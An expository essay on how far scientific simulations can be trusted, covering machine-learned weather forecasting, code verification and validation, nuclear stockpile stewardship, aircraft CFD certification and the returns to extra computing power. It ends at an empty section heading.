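The physics takes a lot of computing, but ECMWF had to do it only once. In ECMWF's comparison of time and energy (2026), producing ERA5 took the same resources as about 83,000 high-resolution physics-based forecasts. A forecast from a trained network takes 1/600,000 of the resources of one physics-based forecast.

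The networks are also more accurate on most measures. ECMWF has run its own network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's forecast errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's. At the earlier rate of about 1% a year, a gain of 10% to 15% in temperature forecasts would have taken a decade or more. As with AlphaFold, researchers had decades of data and an agreed test, and here new results arrived every day.

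Forecasts of extreme weather are more contentious. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 published papers and found that machine-learned models were usually better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their strength. Physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking weather. The largest study in the review covered more than 160,000 local heat records from 2020 alone, and ECMWF's physics-based model beat three machine-learned ones at nearly all forecast ranges.

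Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such comparisons are unfair, because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the likely outcomes, which is milder than the worst of them. They instead compared sets of forecasts, using two Google networks that produce a range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39% to 45% of local heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for the better of the two networks.

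Physics-based forecasts with a standard statistical correction missed about as few records as the networks did, but they predicted too many that never occurred. The networks still scored better overall. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent weakness came from the type of model and the way researchers scored it. However, the evidence covers only heat in a single year, not rain or cyclones.

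A weather event that breaks a local record may also resemble events from other regions in a model's training data. Two machine-learned models forecast the 2024 floods in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Messori and colleagues cite an explanation that the models had learned from similar storms in other regions. When researchers removed all strong tropical cyclones from another model's training data, it predicted the most violent ones poorly.

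ECMWF intends to combine physics-based and machine-learned models, and Messori and colleagues found that such combinations give some of the largest gains. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful warnings of extreme rain 8.5 days ahead when a machine-learned model supplied the surrounding weather, but only three days ahead when a conventional global model did.

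Climate projection lacks the data that made this possible. Nobody has hourly maps of a world 3 °C warmer, and a network that predicts tomorrow's weather well may still get that world's clouds wrong. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers presented in 2024, combines a physics-based core with learned rules for small-scale processes. It can reproduce several decades of recent climate, but its developers say it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Researchers could instead train networks on simulations of a warmer world, but those networks would also learn the simulations' cloud errors, much as force fields reproduce the errors of DFT. Sherwood and Forest see more promise in using machine learning to learn from satellite records how real clouds respond to warming.

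## Why can checking a simulation take longer than running it?

To find out how far to trust a single simulation run, researchers may have to repeat it on other grids, repeat it hundreds of times with different inputs, and do new laboratory experiments. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts with little extra work, because satellites and weather stations measure the next day's weather anyway. In most other simulation sciences, someone has to arrange the check.

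The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides checking a simulation into three parts. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, validation tests whether those equations match reality, and uncertainty quantification works out how errors and unknowns add up in the final prediction. Engineers verify first, because a program with a bug can still match an experiment by luck.

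### Does the program solve its equations?

In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) distinguishes testing a program from testing a single result. To test a program, engineers often choose the answer first. Suppose the program solves u″ = f. A tester picks u = sin x, works out that f must be −sin x, feeds this f to the program and compares the output with sin x. The error should shrink at the theoretical rate as the grid gets finer.

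For a real problem, nobody knows the answer, so engineers compare results from several grids. They assume the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the grid spacing and p is the order of convergence. The example below uses three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. The last column assumes a three-dimensional simulation whose time step shrinks with the grid spacing.

| Grid | Result | Change from previous grid | Estimated error | Computing needed |
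|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.920 | – | 5.5% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.960 | 0.040 | 1.4% | 16 |
| Fine | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.3% | 256 |

The change shrank by a factor of four when the spacing halved, which gives the order:

p = ln(0.040 / 0.010) / ln 2 = 2

If the changes keep shrinking by a factor of four, the results approach a limit:

limit = 0.970 + 0.010 / (2² − 1) = 0.973

Roache also proposed a standard error band, the grid convergence index. It multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, for which the NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial for users of flow simulations, recommends 1.25 when there are three grids:

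index = 1.25 × (0.010 / 0.970) / (2² − 1) = 0.43%

This check takes little extra computing if the engineer wanted to use the fine grid anyway, since the two coarser runs add only 7%. But if the results don't yet follow the expected pattern, the engineer needs a finer grid, which takes 16 times as much computing. This happens often in aerodynamics. Lockard, a NASA researcher, cites an observation that the error may have to fall to 0.1% before the expected pattern appears.

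A program can pass the grid check and still be wrong. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, simulated an electrode used in heart treatment and calculated its impedance, which is 93.95 ohms. He then put five one-line bugs into a correct program, such as swapping the conductivities of blood and tissue. The faulty versions gave answers from 0.4 to 590 ohms, and all five passed the grid check, because a program solving the wrong equations converges just as smoothly as the grid is refined. The most dangerous bug gave 94.16 ohms, close enough to look right. He also had language models write three programs, and one of them passed the grid check without solving the equation.

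Dovelos's own method, which caught every bug, requires the program to return a voltage field and a current field. For this problem, the energy of any voltage field with the right boundary values gives a lower limit for the impedance, and the energy of any current that conserves charge gives an upper limit. A small separate program checks those conditions and calculates both limits, so the true answer of the stated model must lie between them. The fast version of this checker takes 4% to 15% of the time his solver needs to compute both fields, though computing the second field takes about as long as computing the first. Checking can therefore be quick, at least for a steady, linear problem like this one. For turbulent flow, where the grid misses important small motions, the National Research Council still listed error bounds as a research topic in 2012.

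### When forty methods agree

Chemists and physicists have successfully verified simulation software on a large scale. Many programs solve the equations of DFT, and they used to give noticeably different answers for the same material. In 2016, Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, a group of 69 developers and expert users, published *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*, which compared 15 programs, run with 40 numerical methods, on crystals of 71 elements. They squeezed and stretched each simulated crystal by 6% of its volume and compared the resulting energy curves, which took 18,602 calculations.

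Most of the recent methods agreed to within about 1 millielectronvolt per atom, or 0.02 kcal/mol. Precise laboratory measurements of copper, silver and gold differ from one another by about as much. Published values for the size of silicon's repeating unit once varied by 0.05 ångströms, but the newest versions of the programs agreed to within 0.01 ångströms. Older methods agreed less closely, which is evidence that developers had been improving their programs for years.

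All 40 methods used the same approximate functional, PBE, so they share its errors however well they agree. Lejaeghere and colleagues compared the programs with each other, not with experiments. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 960 crystals that together cover every element from hydrogen to curium. Most of these crystals are unstable in nature, so nobody could have measured them, but verification only involves checking whether the programs return the same solution.

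### Why old experiments are not enough

Validating a simulation requires measurements, and the easiest to get are those already published. *A Proposed Methodology for Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification, Calibration, and Validation* (Aeschliman, Oberkampf and Blottner) calls this way of validating flow simulations "difficult and unsatisfactory" when the experimenters collected the data for another purpose. A simulation of air flowing over a wing needs the wing's exact shape, its surface temperature and the turbulence of the incoming air. If an old paper leaves one of these out, the engineer has to guess it. A wrong guess may make an accurate simulation disagree with the measurements, or an inaccurate one agree with them.

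Engineers therefore prefer experiments that are designed together with the simulation and that measure every input the program needs. They also want to quantify how well the results agree. In *Validation methodology in computational fluid dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano criticise the standard practice of plotting the computed and measured curves together and judging the match by eye.

Researchers also have to check a model against data they didn't use to adjust it. Most models contain numbers that researchers calibrate, meaning they adjust them until the output fits known measurements, so a good fit to those measurements doesn't test the model. Blind tests such as CASP, the protein structure competition, prevent researchers from fitting a model to the test data.

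*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) cites a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared the forecasts of calibrated groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modellers had calibrated them on a record too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Other common causes of error were a wrong picture of the underground system and unexpected later changes.

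A good fit proves little because different assumptions can produce the same measurements. For example, hydrologists know the water levels in wells much better than they know how easily water passes through the rock. If both the rock's permeability and the amount of rain seeping into it were twice as high as assumed, the steady water levels would be the same, but a pollutant would travel twice as fast.

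### Can anybody validate a model of nature?

Oreskes and colleagues concluded from such problems that "verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible." They used "verification" to mean proof that a model is true, which demands much more than checking that a program solves its equations.

They argue that a proof works only in a closed system, where every relevant fact is known. Mathematics can be closed, but an aquifer or the climate never is, because modellers have to estimate some inputs, average over small-scale structure and rely on further assumptions to interpret their measurements. If a prediction fails, they often can't tell which assumption caused the failure. If it succeeds, a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled. A successful prediction therefore doesn't prove that the model is true, just as finding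 somebody at home doesn't prove that it is raining, even if they always stay at home on rainy days.

Successful predictions can still make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and say it is always partial. They think models are most useful for challenging existing ideas and for showing where more data are needed. In *Models in the Geosciences*, Bokulich and Oreskes (2017) describe modelling as an indispensable tool.

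Engineers reply that they never meant proof. According to the National Research Council, verification and validation "are not yes/no questions" but measurements of how large a difference is. A model may be accurate enough for one quantity and purpose but useless for another. Engineers testing a model of a bridge ask whether it predicts the load on a beam to within, say, 5%, not whether the model is true.

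The reply answers most of the philosophical argument, which would count equally against any scientific theory, but it doesn't remove the practical worry. The National Research Council itself says a validation gives direct information only about conditions the measurements cover, and people often build models to predict conditions nobody can measure. The dispute is also partly about words, and on that point some modellers sided with the critics. *Ground-water models* (1993), by the hydrologists Bredehoeft and Konikow, argues that the public hears "validated" as "correct", whatever caveats the modellers add.

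### Why error bars take so many runs

Suppose an engineer wants to predict how long a ball takes to fall 100 metres but does not know the strength of gravity, g, exactly. Without air resistance, the time is √(2h/g), where h is the height. If g could be anywhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, the ball takes between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. She then drops a ball from 50 metres and times it to within 0.1 seconds. From this she can calculate g to within about 6% and predict the 100-metre time to within about 0.14 seconds.

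The National Research Council uses a harder version with air resistance. In this hypothetical example, experimenters drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from at most 60 metres and want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, but its surface is different and nobody has tested the model from that height. The calculation gives an error bar for the known sources of uncertainty. The report calls it an "open question" how much wider that bar should be to allow for the untested ball and height.

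With a formula, it takes two calculations to find the range of answers that the range of g allows. A large simulation has no such formula, so engineers run it again for each combination of inputs. Trying ten values of each uncertain input takes 100 runs for two inputs and a million for six. Random sampling avoids this growth, because the precision of an average depends on the number of runs and not on the number of inputs. A hundred runs are enough to find the average result to within a tenth of the spread of the results.

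Rare events require far more runs. If a part fails in one case out of 1,000, an engineer needs about 100 simulated failures to estimate that probability to within 10%, which takes about 100,000 runs. At an hour per run on one machine, that is more than eleven years. The National Research Council also recommends verifying results over the full range of inputs, so some of these runs need their own grid check.

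A common way to avoid running the simulation many times is to fit a surrogate model to a small number of runs and sample the surrogate instead. In the falling-ball example, 20 runs are enough. The surrogate has its own errors, which somebody also has to check.

### Checking a surrogate

Most methods for checking ordinary simulations do not work on neural networks, which have no grid to refine. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) point out that theory rarely predicts how fast a network's error should fall as it gets more data. They add that the error often stops falling because training settles on a mediocre solution. Developers usually just test the network on examples they held back from training, which Jakeman and colleagues consider insufficient.

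Tests of this kind reveal little about unfamiliar cases. Conformal prediction, a popular method, measures a network's errors on held-back examples and makes the error bar wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. Dovelos tried it on networks that predict the field around his electrode. In 14 tests outside the range of the training data, the error bars never contained the true value, while his guaranteed limits always did. The limits were at most 0.0021% apart inside the training range but between 0.3% and 25% apart outside it, which showed that something was wrong.

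Another approach is to detect unfamiliar cases and send them back to the slow program. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) did this for networks that predict whether the edge of a fusion plasma is stable. One network trained on other data ranked the test cases in reverse order, and the detector correctly prevented its use on them.

But the alarm limits how much time the surrogate can save. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes networks that run 25 and 70 times faster than the programs they imitate. With the alarm on, a quarter of the cases go back to the original program. If all cases take equally long, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to less than a factor of four.

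In a long simulation, the alarm that guards against a network's errors can cancel the entire speedup. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used a neural network to replace one step in a simulation of a collapsing star, the exchange of energy between neutrinos and matter. The network was 5.8 times faster than the original routine. But that routine took only 17% of the time on the processor that determined the run time, so even an instantaneous network would have made the simulation just 1.2 times as fast. The network's small errors also pushed the star into states unlike any in its training data. The alarm then sent 97% to almost 100% of the calculations back to the original routine, which made the simulation about 5% slower than without the network. One run with the alarm never crashed, but its density drifted until it was 20% too low. Tests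 on held-back data had given no useful warning, because among similar networks the more accurate ones did not last longer in the simulation.

This is an unfavourable case because the network replaced a small part of the program. Weather networks replace all of it, so no old code remains to slow them down. Researchers can now also prove some things about networks of that size. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) reports guaranteed limits on the regional temperatures that a weather network with 572.5 million parameters can predict. Each proof took at most a few hours on one graphics processor, which is still far longer than such a network needs for a forecast. The limits constrain the network's output but do not show that the forecast is right. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns of a similar problem in physics, where researchers train networks to give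 the same answer whichever of two simulations supplied the data, even though nature may differ from both.

### Is checking the bottleneck?

No survey seems to have measured how much of a simulation science's time goes into checking. The closest figures come from single projects, such as one in which 69 people compared DFT programs on one property with one functional. These figures show that thorough checking can be a major undertaking, but they can't be used to work out its share of the field's work.

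The history of DFT suggests that checking often doesn't slow a field down because researchers skip it. Lejaeghere and colleagues reported that more than 15,000 papers a year were using DFT programs by the time of their comparison, and they knew of no earlier systematic test of the programs' precision. Research on machine-learned solvers has a similar problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method for simulating fluids, and found that 60 of them had used a weak method for comparison. Skipping these checks made it harder to know which papers to believe.

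Faster machines also speed up verification and most uncertainty quantification, because these checks rely on finer grids and repeated runs. In lattice QCD, where the equations are not in doubt, compute limits the checks almost as much as it limits the results. Validation is the part that can hold a field back however much computing it has, because faster machines can't replace an experiment that nobody has done. The claim that checking is the bottleneck therefore fits groundwater, climate sensitivity and new materials much better than it fits particle physics.

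Some of the human work is being automated. Bosoni and colleagues wrote software that chooses the settings for each DFT program, runs the calculations and recovers from common crashes, so developers can test a new method against the 960 crystals without assembling another team of 69 people.

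## What happened where simulation had to replace physical tests?

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush halted underground nuclear tests, and the United States could no longer check a complete nuclear weapon by experiment. Aircraft makers could still run physical tests, but wind tunnels and test flights are slow and expensive, so they have tried to replace them with calculations as much as they can. Simulation replaced some physical tests in both fields, and both then needed new experiments to find out how far to trust it.

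### Seven thousand times more computing in ten years

The United States carried out more than 1,000 full-scale nuclear tests in the 47 years before it stopped testing in 1992. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) describes how the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories relied on these tests to design weapons and to certify that existing ones worked. The laboratories also ran simulations, mostly simple ones in one or two dimensions, which they could check against test results. Once testing stopped, they had no new results to check simulations against. The weapons would also stay in service much longer than planned, and many replacement parts could not be identical to the originals because manufacturing had changed.

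Vic Reis, who took charge of the weapons programme in 1993, replaced testing with "stockpile stewardship", which combined closer inspection of ageing weapons, new experimental facilities and a simulation programme called the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). ASCI's software had to be ready within about ten years, so that people who had worked on real tests could validate it. They understood the old data best, and the laboratories expected most of them to retire or leave by then.

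Livermore estimated that sufficiently accurate simulations would need more than 100 teraflops, while its best computer reached 0.0137. To close that gap in ten years, computing power had to double about every nine months. Doubling every two years would have made computers only 32 times faster in that time, not the 7,300 times needed. The supercomputer market was shrinking, so the laboratories worked with manufacturers to develop machines that linked thousands of cheap, mass-produced processors. Many people thought such machines would be impossible to program effectively or would break down too often to be useful.

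In 1996, ASCI Red at Sandia became the first computer to pass one teraflops, according to Sandia Lab News. In 2005 IBM supplied the 100-teraflops Purple and the 360-teraflops Blue Gene/L, the type of machine that physicists later used to calculate the proton's mass. ASCI spent $5.2 billion in its first decade, more than 80% of it on people. Russell (2015), in *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*, credits ASCI and the wider stewardship programme with driving much of American supercomputing for some time. Livermore's later El Capitan was planned to run at more than 2 million teraflops, 20,000 times the speed of Purple, and to cost $600 million, according to The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*.

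In his history of ASCI, Larzelere concludes that it met all its major goals. He had helped lead the programme, and Livermore commissioned the history, but the computing goal, at least, is easy to confirm. Outsiders cannot judge how well the simulations predict a weapon's behaviour, because most of the evidence is secret and there have been no full US tests since 1992 to compare them with.

### Who vouches for the weapons

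Each year the directors of the three laboratories state in writing whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. The Los Alamos director explains in Mason (2021), *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, that the laboratory's letter goes out in September to the secretaries of energy and defence and to the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments. The commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nuclear forces, also writes an assessment. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a law that requires the two secretaries to send the reports to the President by 1 March and the President to forward them to Congress by 15 March.

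Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons’ reliability* reports that scientists and engineers work on the assessment all year, and that reviewers inside and outside the laboratory check the letter's contents. Simulation is only part of the evidence, because the yearly judgement still draws on data from explosions that took place decades ago. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* stresses the importance of the laboratory's archive of old data.

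The laboratories also compare each design's safety margin with the uncertainty in the calculation. For example, if a bridge has to carry 10 tonnes and engineers calculate that it would fail at 13, the margin is 3 tonnes. With an uncertainty of 2 tonnes, the margin is 1.5 times the uncertainty, which is reassuring. If a second team puts the uncertainty at 4 tonnes, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the same bridge looks doubtful. In 2006, 14 years after the last test, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* found important differences in how the laboratories understood and applied this method. Two technical reviews strongly supported the method but considered it to be at an early stage.

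The directors have an interest in the programme's success. Reis said in 2005 that the first thing he had to do was "to save the Laboratories", and the test ban gave him the reason. But a director who lost confidence in the simulations could ask for more money or for new tests, so it is unclear which way this interest would bias the letters.

### A laser to check the programs

Reis wanted large experiments as well as large computers. The biggest experiment is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009. It fires 192 laser beams at a tiny target to start nuclear fusion, so scientists can compare their simulations with measurements at temperatures and pressures that few other experiments can reach. The laboratories also run experiments in Nevada that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

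Livermore's simulations had suggested that the laser could achieve ignition, and the first campaign aimed to do so by 2012. It failed, and it took until December 2022 for fusion to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The delay was a serious warning about model error and shows why the laboratories could not rely on computers alone, since some of the world's best-funded simulations had been wrong about an experiment that people could do. The weapon simulations may be more accurate, because scientists could check them against records of more than 1,000 tests, whereas nobody had achieved ignition with a laser.

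### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Aircraft designers simulate airflow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the space around the aircraft into millions of cells. They try out many shapes on the computer and build models of only the promising ones, much as chemists screen candidate materials by calculation. Boeing (2003) said it had tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for the 767, which entered service in 1982, and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 7E7, later renamed the 787. Boeing (2004) gave similar figures, with as many as 60 wing designs in the past and fewer than a dozen for the new plane. The 7E7 figures are forecasts from a company promoting its aircraft, but they imply that simulation would eliminate about four fifths of the wing designs tested in wind tunnels.

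Developing the whole aircraft did not become faster:

| Airliner | Programme launch | First passenger service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | July 1978 | September 1982 | 4.2 |
| 777 | October 1990 | June 1995 | 4.7 |
| 787 | April 2004 | October 2011 | 7.5 |

Boeing launched the 777X, the next version of the 777, in November 2013, and in October 2025 it postponed the first delivery to 2027. CFD did not cause these delays. The 787 had a new kind of composite structure, and suppliers delivered many sections late or unfinished. The dates also exclude much of the early design work, where CFD helps most. Still, any time Boeing saved on wing design was small compared with the time it lost elsewhere.

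Wind tunnels also stayed in use. Boeing ran tests for the 787 in a European tunnel to check and improve the high-lift system, the flaps and slats that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. Griffiths and Wright, in *Performance Testing with High Productivity in a Low Speed Flight Reynolds Number*, say that a 1% better ratio of lift to drag at take-off lets the aircraft carry 2,800 pounds (1.3 tonnes) more payload, so even a small prediction error matters. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boeing 777X wind tunnel testing under way* (2013) reported that low-speed tests for the 777X would take about five months, with high-speed tests to follow.

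### Where the air leaves the wing

When a plane is cruising, air flows smoothly along the wing's surface. The usual programs calculate the average flow and estimate the effect of turbulence with a formula, much as climate models estimate clouds. This method, called RANS, works well while the air stays attached to the wing. When a plane flies slowly with its nose high, the air separates from the wing and breaks up into large eddies, and the formula becomes unreliable.

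Designers need to know exactly when this happens because it limits the wing's lift. The lowest speed at which a plane can stay in level flight is

V = √(2W / (ρSC))

where W is the plane's weight, ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the wing and C is the maximum lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape. If C is 10% lower than the program predicts, the plane needs 5% more speed. The distance needed to reach a given speed grows with its square, so the plane also needs about 11% more runway.

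The journalist Keith Button reports that a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in April 2011 during a test of take-off with one engine. The company wanted to certify a low take-off speed so that the jet could use short runways. Part of the wing stalled just above the ground, and all four people on board died. Accident investigators said Gulfstream had not checked the planned speeds by simulation or other physics-based analysis, which could have revealed the danger. Such a calculation might have prevented the deaths even if it was too inaccurate to replace the test flight.

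Large eddy simulation computes the larger eddies directly and uses a formula only for the smaller ones. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford, told Button that RANS takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores to simulate a whole aircraft in cruise. Large eddy simulation takes ten times longer for the same case and gives the same answer. Near the limits of flight it is more accurate, and the maximum lift it predicts differs from that of RANS by 10% to 15%, but the calculation needs 10,000 to 100,000 cores.

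NASA commissioned a plan to solve this problem, the *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues, 2014). Its goal was that by 2030 one engineer could run a large set of simulations within about a day, to an accuracy chosen in advance and without managing each run. *Progress Toward Realizing the CFD Vision 2030* (Chawner, 2022) still called the goals "generally aspirational". Faster hardware had helped, but only after a lot of human work. One NASA program needed years of reprogramming before it could use 6,144 graphics processors to cut some simulations from several years to several days.

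NASA had set researchers the goal of predicting an airliner's maximum lift to within 5%, and in 2025 *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues) reported substantial progress. The most successful method simplifies the thin layer of air next to the wing and computes the large eddies elsewhere. But nobody had yet shown that it could predict the lift of a realistic wing not already used for validation. At low angles of attack it often did worse than RANS, and it still needed experts to set up the grid. Aerospace America's review of the year was more enthusiastic and called the progress "encouraging", but one of its two contributors had co-written NASA's summary, so it adds little independent evidence.

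NASA pays for physical experiments alongside the simulation programs, and researchers expect years of further tests on its standard high-lift model. They also have to simulate the wind tunnel, including its walls and how the model bends, because a wing behaves differently in a tunnel than in open air.

### Certification by analysis

Alonso says a manufacturer usually needs 12 to 18 months to fly all the manoeuvres that certification requires. Under certification by analysis, the manufacturer would replace some of these flights, or some ground tests, with calculations that give an equivalent level of safety. Robert Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners, told Button that the calculations could eventually replace half of the test conditions.

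Aviation regulators already accept simulation for narrow purposes. Airlines often add a domed antenna cover to the top of an aircraft, and manufacturers have certified large ones partly by analysis since the early 2000s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, have accepted computational fluid dynamics as proof that these covers do not cause dangerous vibration. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) lets manufacturers certify seats with computer models that they have validated in dynamic tests. For the aircraft's structure, the FAA's *AC 25.307-1* (2014) explains that manufacturers must do physical tests unless they have shown that their analysis is reliable. Composite airframes still need extensive testing, according to *Reliability of Composite Analysis* by EASA specialists Herman and Doeland.

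A completely new aircraft is harder to certify this way because there are no test data from a similar aircraft. EASA decides case by case, and Willem Doeland told Button that the agency wants more tests the further a design moves from what it knows. Regulators also need to know how wrong a calculation might be. Alonso would want simulations to show that a plane meets a safety requirement at least 99.9999% of the time. He hopes that running 100,000 simulations will become normal within 10 to 15 years. Even if none of them failed, regulators could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 33,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and the result would still depend on the model being right.

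Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German aerospace centre DLR are trying to agree on how to calculate these uncertainties. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants add a three-metre antenna cover to a standard model aircraft, calculate the loads on it and estimate the total error. Results are due in January 2027. The exercise does not address how much confidence is enough, which the industry still has to settle with the regulators.

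*DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (Aviation Week, June 2026) still called the approach a "long-pursued idea". DLR had tried it on the Airbus A320's flaps with regulators on the team, and its calculations matched existing test results. But DLR's Markus Fischer said, "At the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust."

### Did the experiments disappear or move?

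Sceptics can point out that many experiments changed form instead of ending. The weapons laboratories gave up underground explosions but built lasers for experiments, and aircraft makers test fewer wings but still need wind tunnel data, because neither field has found a way to validate a simulation without measurements. In aviation, the visible saving is in wind tunnel models, but aircraft development as a whole has not become faster.

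However, the new experiments serve a different purpose from the old ones. A wind tunnel test of one wing mainly helps its designers, while a good measurement of a standard wing can improve the programs that every manufacturer uses. Simulation can also inform decisions that tests alone could not, though its predictions in these cases are the hardest to check. Engineers can study how a weapon part might age before it has aged, and Gregg points to combinations of engine failures that would be difficult or impossible for a test pilot to fly.

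Weapons laboratories accepted simulation much faster than aviation regulators did, and accuracy does not explain the difference. CFD is easier to validate than a weapon simulation because engineers can fly the finished aircraft. But the FAA and EASA can insist on a test flight whenever they doubt a calculation, and they lose little by refusing a risky shortcut. A laboratory director who doubts a weapon simulation can only ask the President to consider ending the testing moratorium.

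## How much scientific output does more computing power buy?

Outsiders can't tell how much the American weapons laboratories' faster computers improved their predictions, but researchers in some other fields publish figures for computing power and performance. In the best-documented fields, each tenfold increase in computing power improved the results by roughly the same amount, so steady progress took exponentially more computing. The effect on research output is much harder to establish. American universities with supercomputers produce more papers and doctorates in some sciences, but nobody has shown that the computers are the reason.

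### The same gain for every factor of ten

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in two games and three practical fields. For each field they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The number b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

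| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Chess and Go programs earn Elo ratings by beating strong opponents, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. The weather forecasts come from NOAA, the US weather agency. Its average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the line accounts for 73% to 92% of the variation. The protein scores come from CASP, the blind competition in which AlphaFold did well. Oil companies simulate how seismic waves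 reflect off layers of rock, and an exploratory offshore well counts as a success if it is not dry.

NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five or six years. Each tenfold increase removed another third of a degree from the error, so removing a whole degree took about a thousand times as much computing power, or 17 years of growth.

Chess shows why steady improvement can require exponentially more computing. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program needs ten times as much computing for each extra move it looks ahead. Looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million. Thompson and colleagues expect the same pattern in much of science and engineering, where researchers use extra computing for finer grids, deeper searches and repeated runs.

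However, whether the improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies a program's odds of winning by four. Measured in odds instead of rating points, playing strength grows roughly as computing power raised to the 0.6, so returns still diminish, but much less severely.

Economists usually assume a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, and it describes the data about as well as the straight lines do. The exponents are small, from 0.02 for week-ahead forecasts to 0.11 for BP. For chess the exponent is 0.05, so doubling the computing power raises the rating by about 3.5%. Estimates for ordinary physical capital in national economies run from 0.25 to 0.4, so doubling it raises output by 19% to 32%. Computing power contributed so much to these fields because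 people could increase it by factors of thousands or millions, which nobody can do with buildings or machinery.

### Five protein programs and one oil company

Some of the estimates rest on very little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein prediction and found only five programs whose computing power they could determine. They had to assume that the first AlphaFold used four times as much computing power as a similar program.

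The study was meant to cover four oil companies but ended up covering only BP. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's reported success rate jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. BP's figures also needed a correction, because companies drill the easiest places first. If BP's computing power had stayed the same, its success rate would have fallen by an estimated 14 percentage points a year.

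That correction makes the 43-point gain hard to take literally. The estimates imply that BP's computing power, which grew by about 70% a year, added 10 points to the success rate annually while harder geology took away 14. Both trends are implausibly large for a rate that must stay between 0% and 100%. Because BP's computing power rose almost steadily over the years as the geology got harder, the data can hardly separate the two effects.

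Any two quantities that rise over time will look related on a graph. To guard against this, Thompson and colleagues tested whether larger jumps in computing power coincided with larger jumps in performance. The estimate for Go fell only slightly, but BP's halved and the one for chess dropped from 242 to 93 points. The relationship held for three-day weather forecasts but was not statistically clear for forecasts four to seven days ahead. The test is strict because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

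The paper's main evidence for cause and effect comes from the fields' own experiments. Forecasters, for example, can run a program for twice its usual time and see whether the forecast improves before they ask for a faster computer. Such experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't confirm the size of the gains in the table, because the programs were changing too.

### How much of the credit belongs to algorithms?

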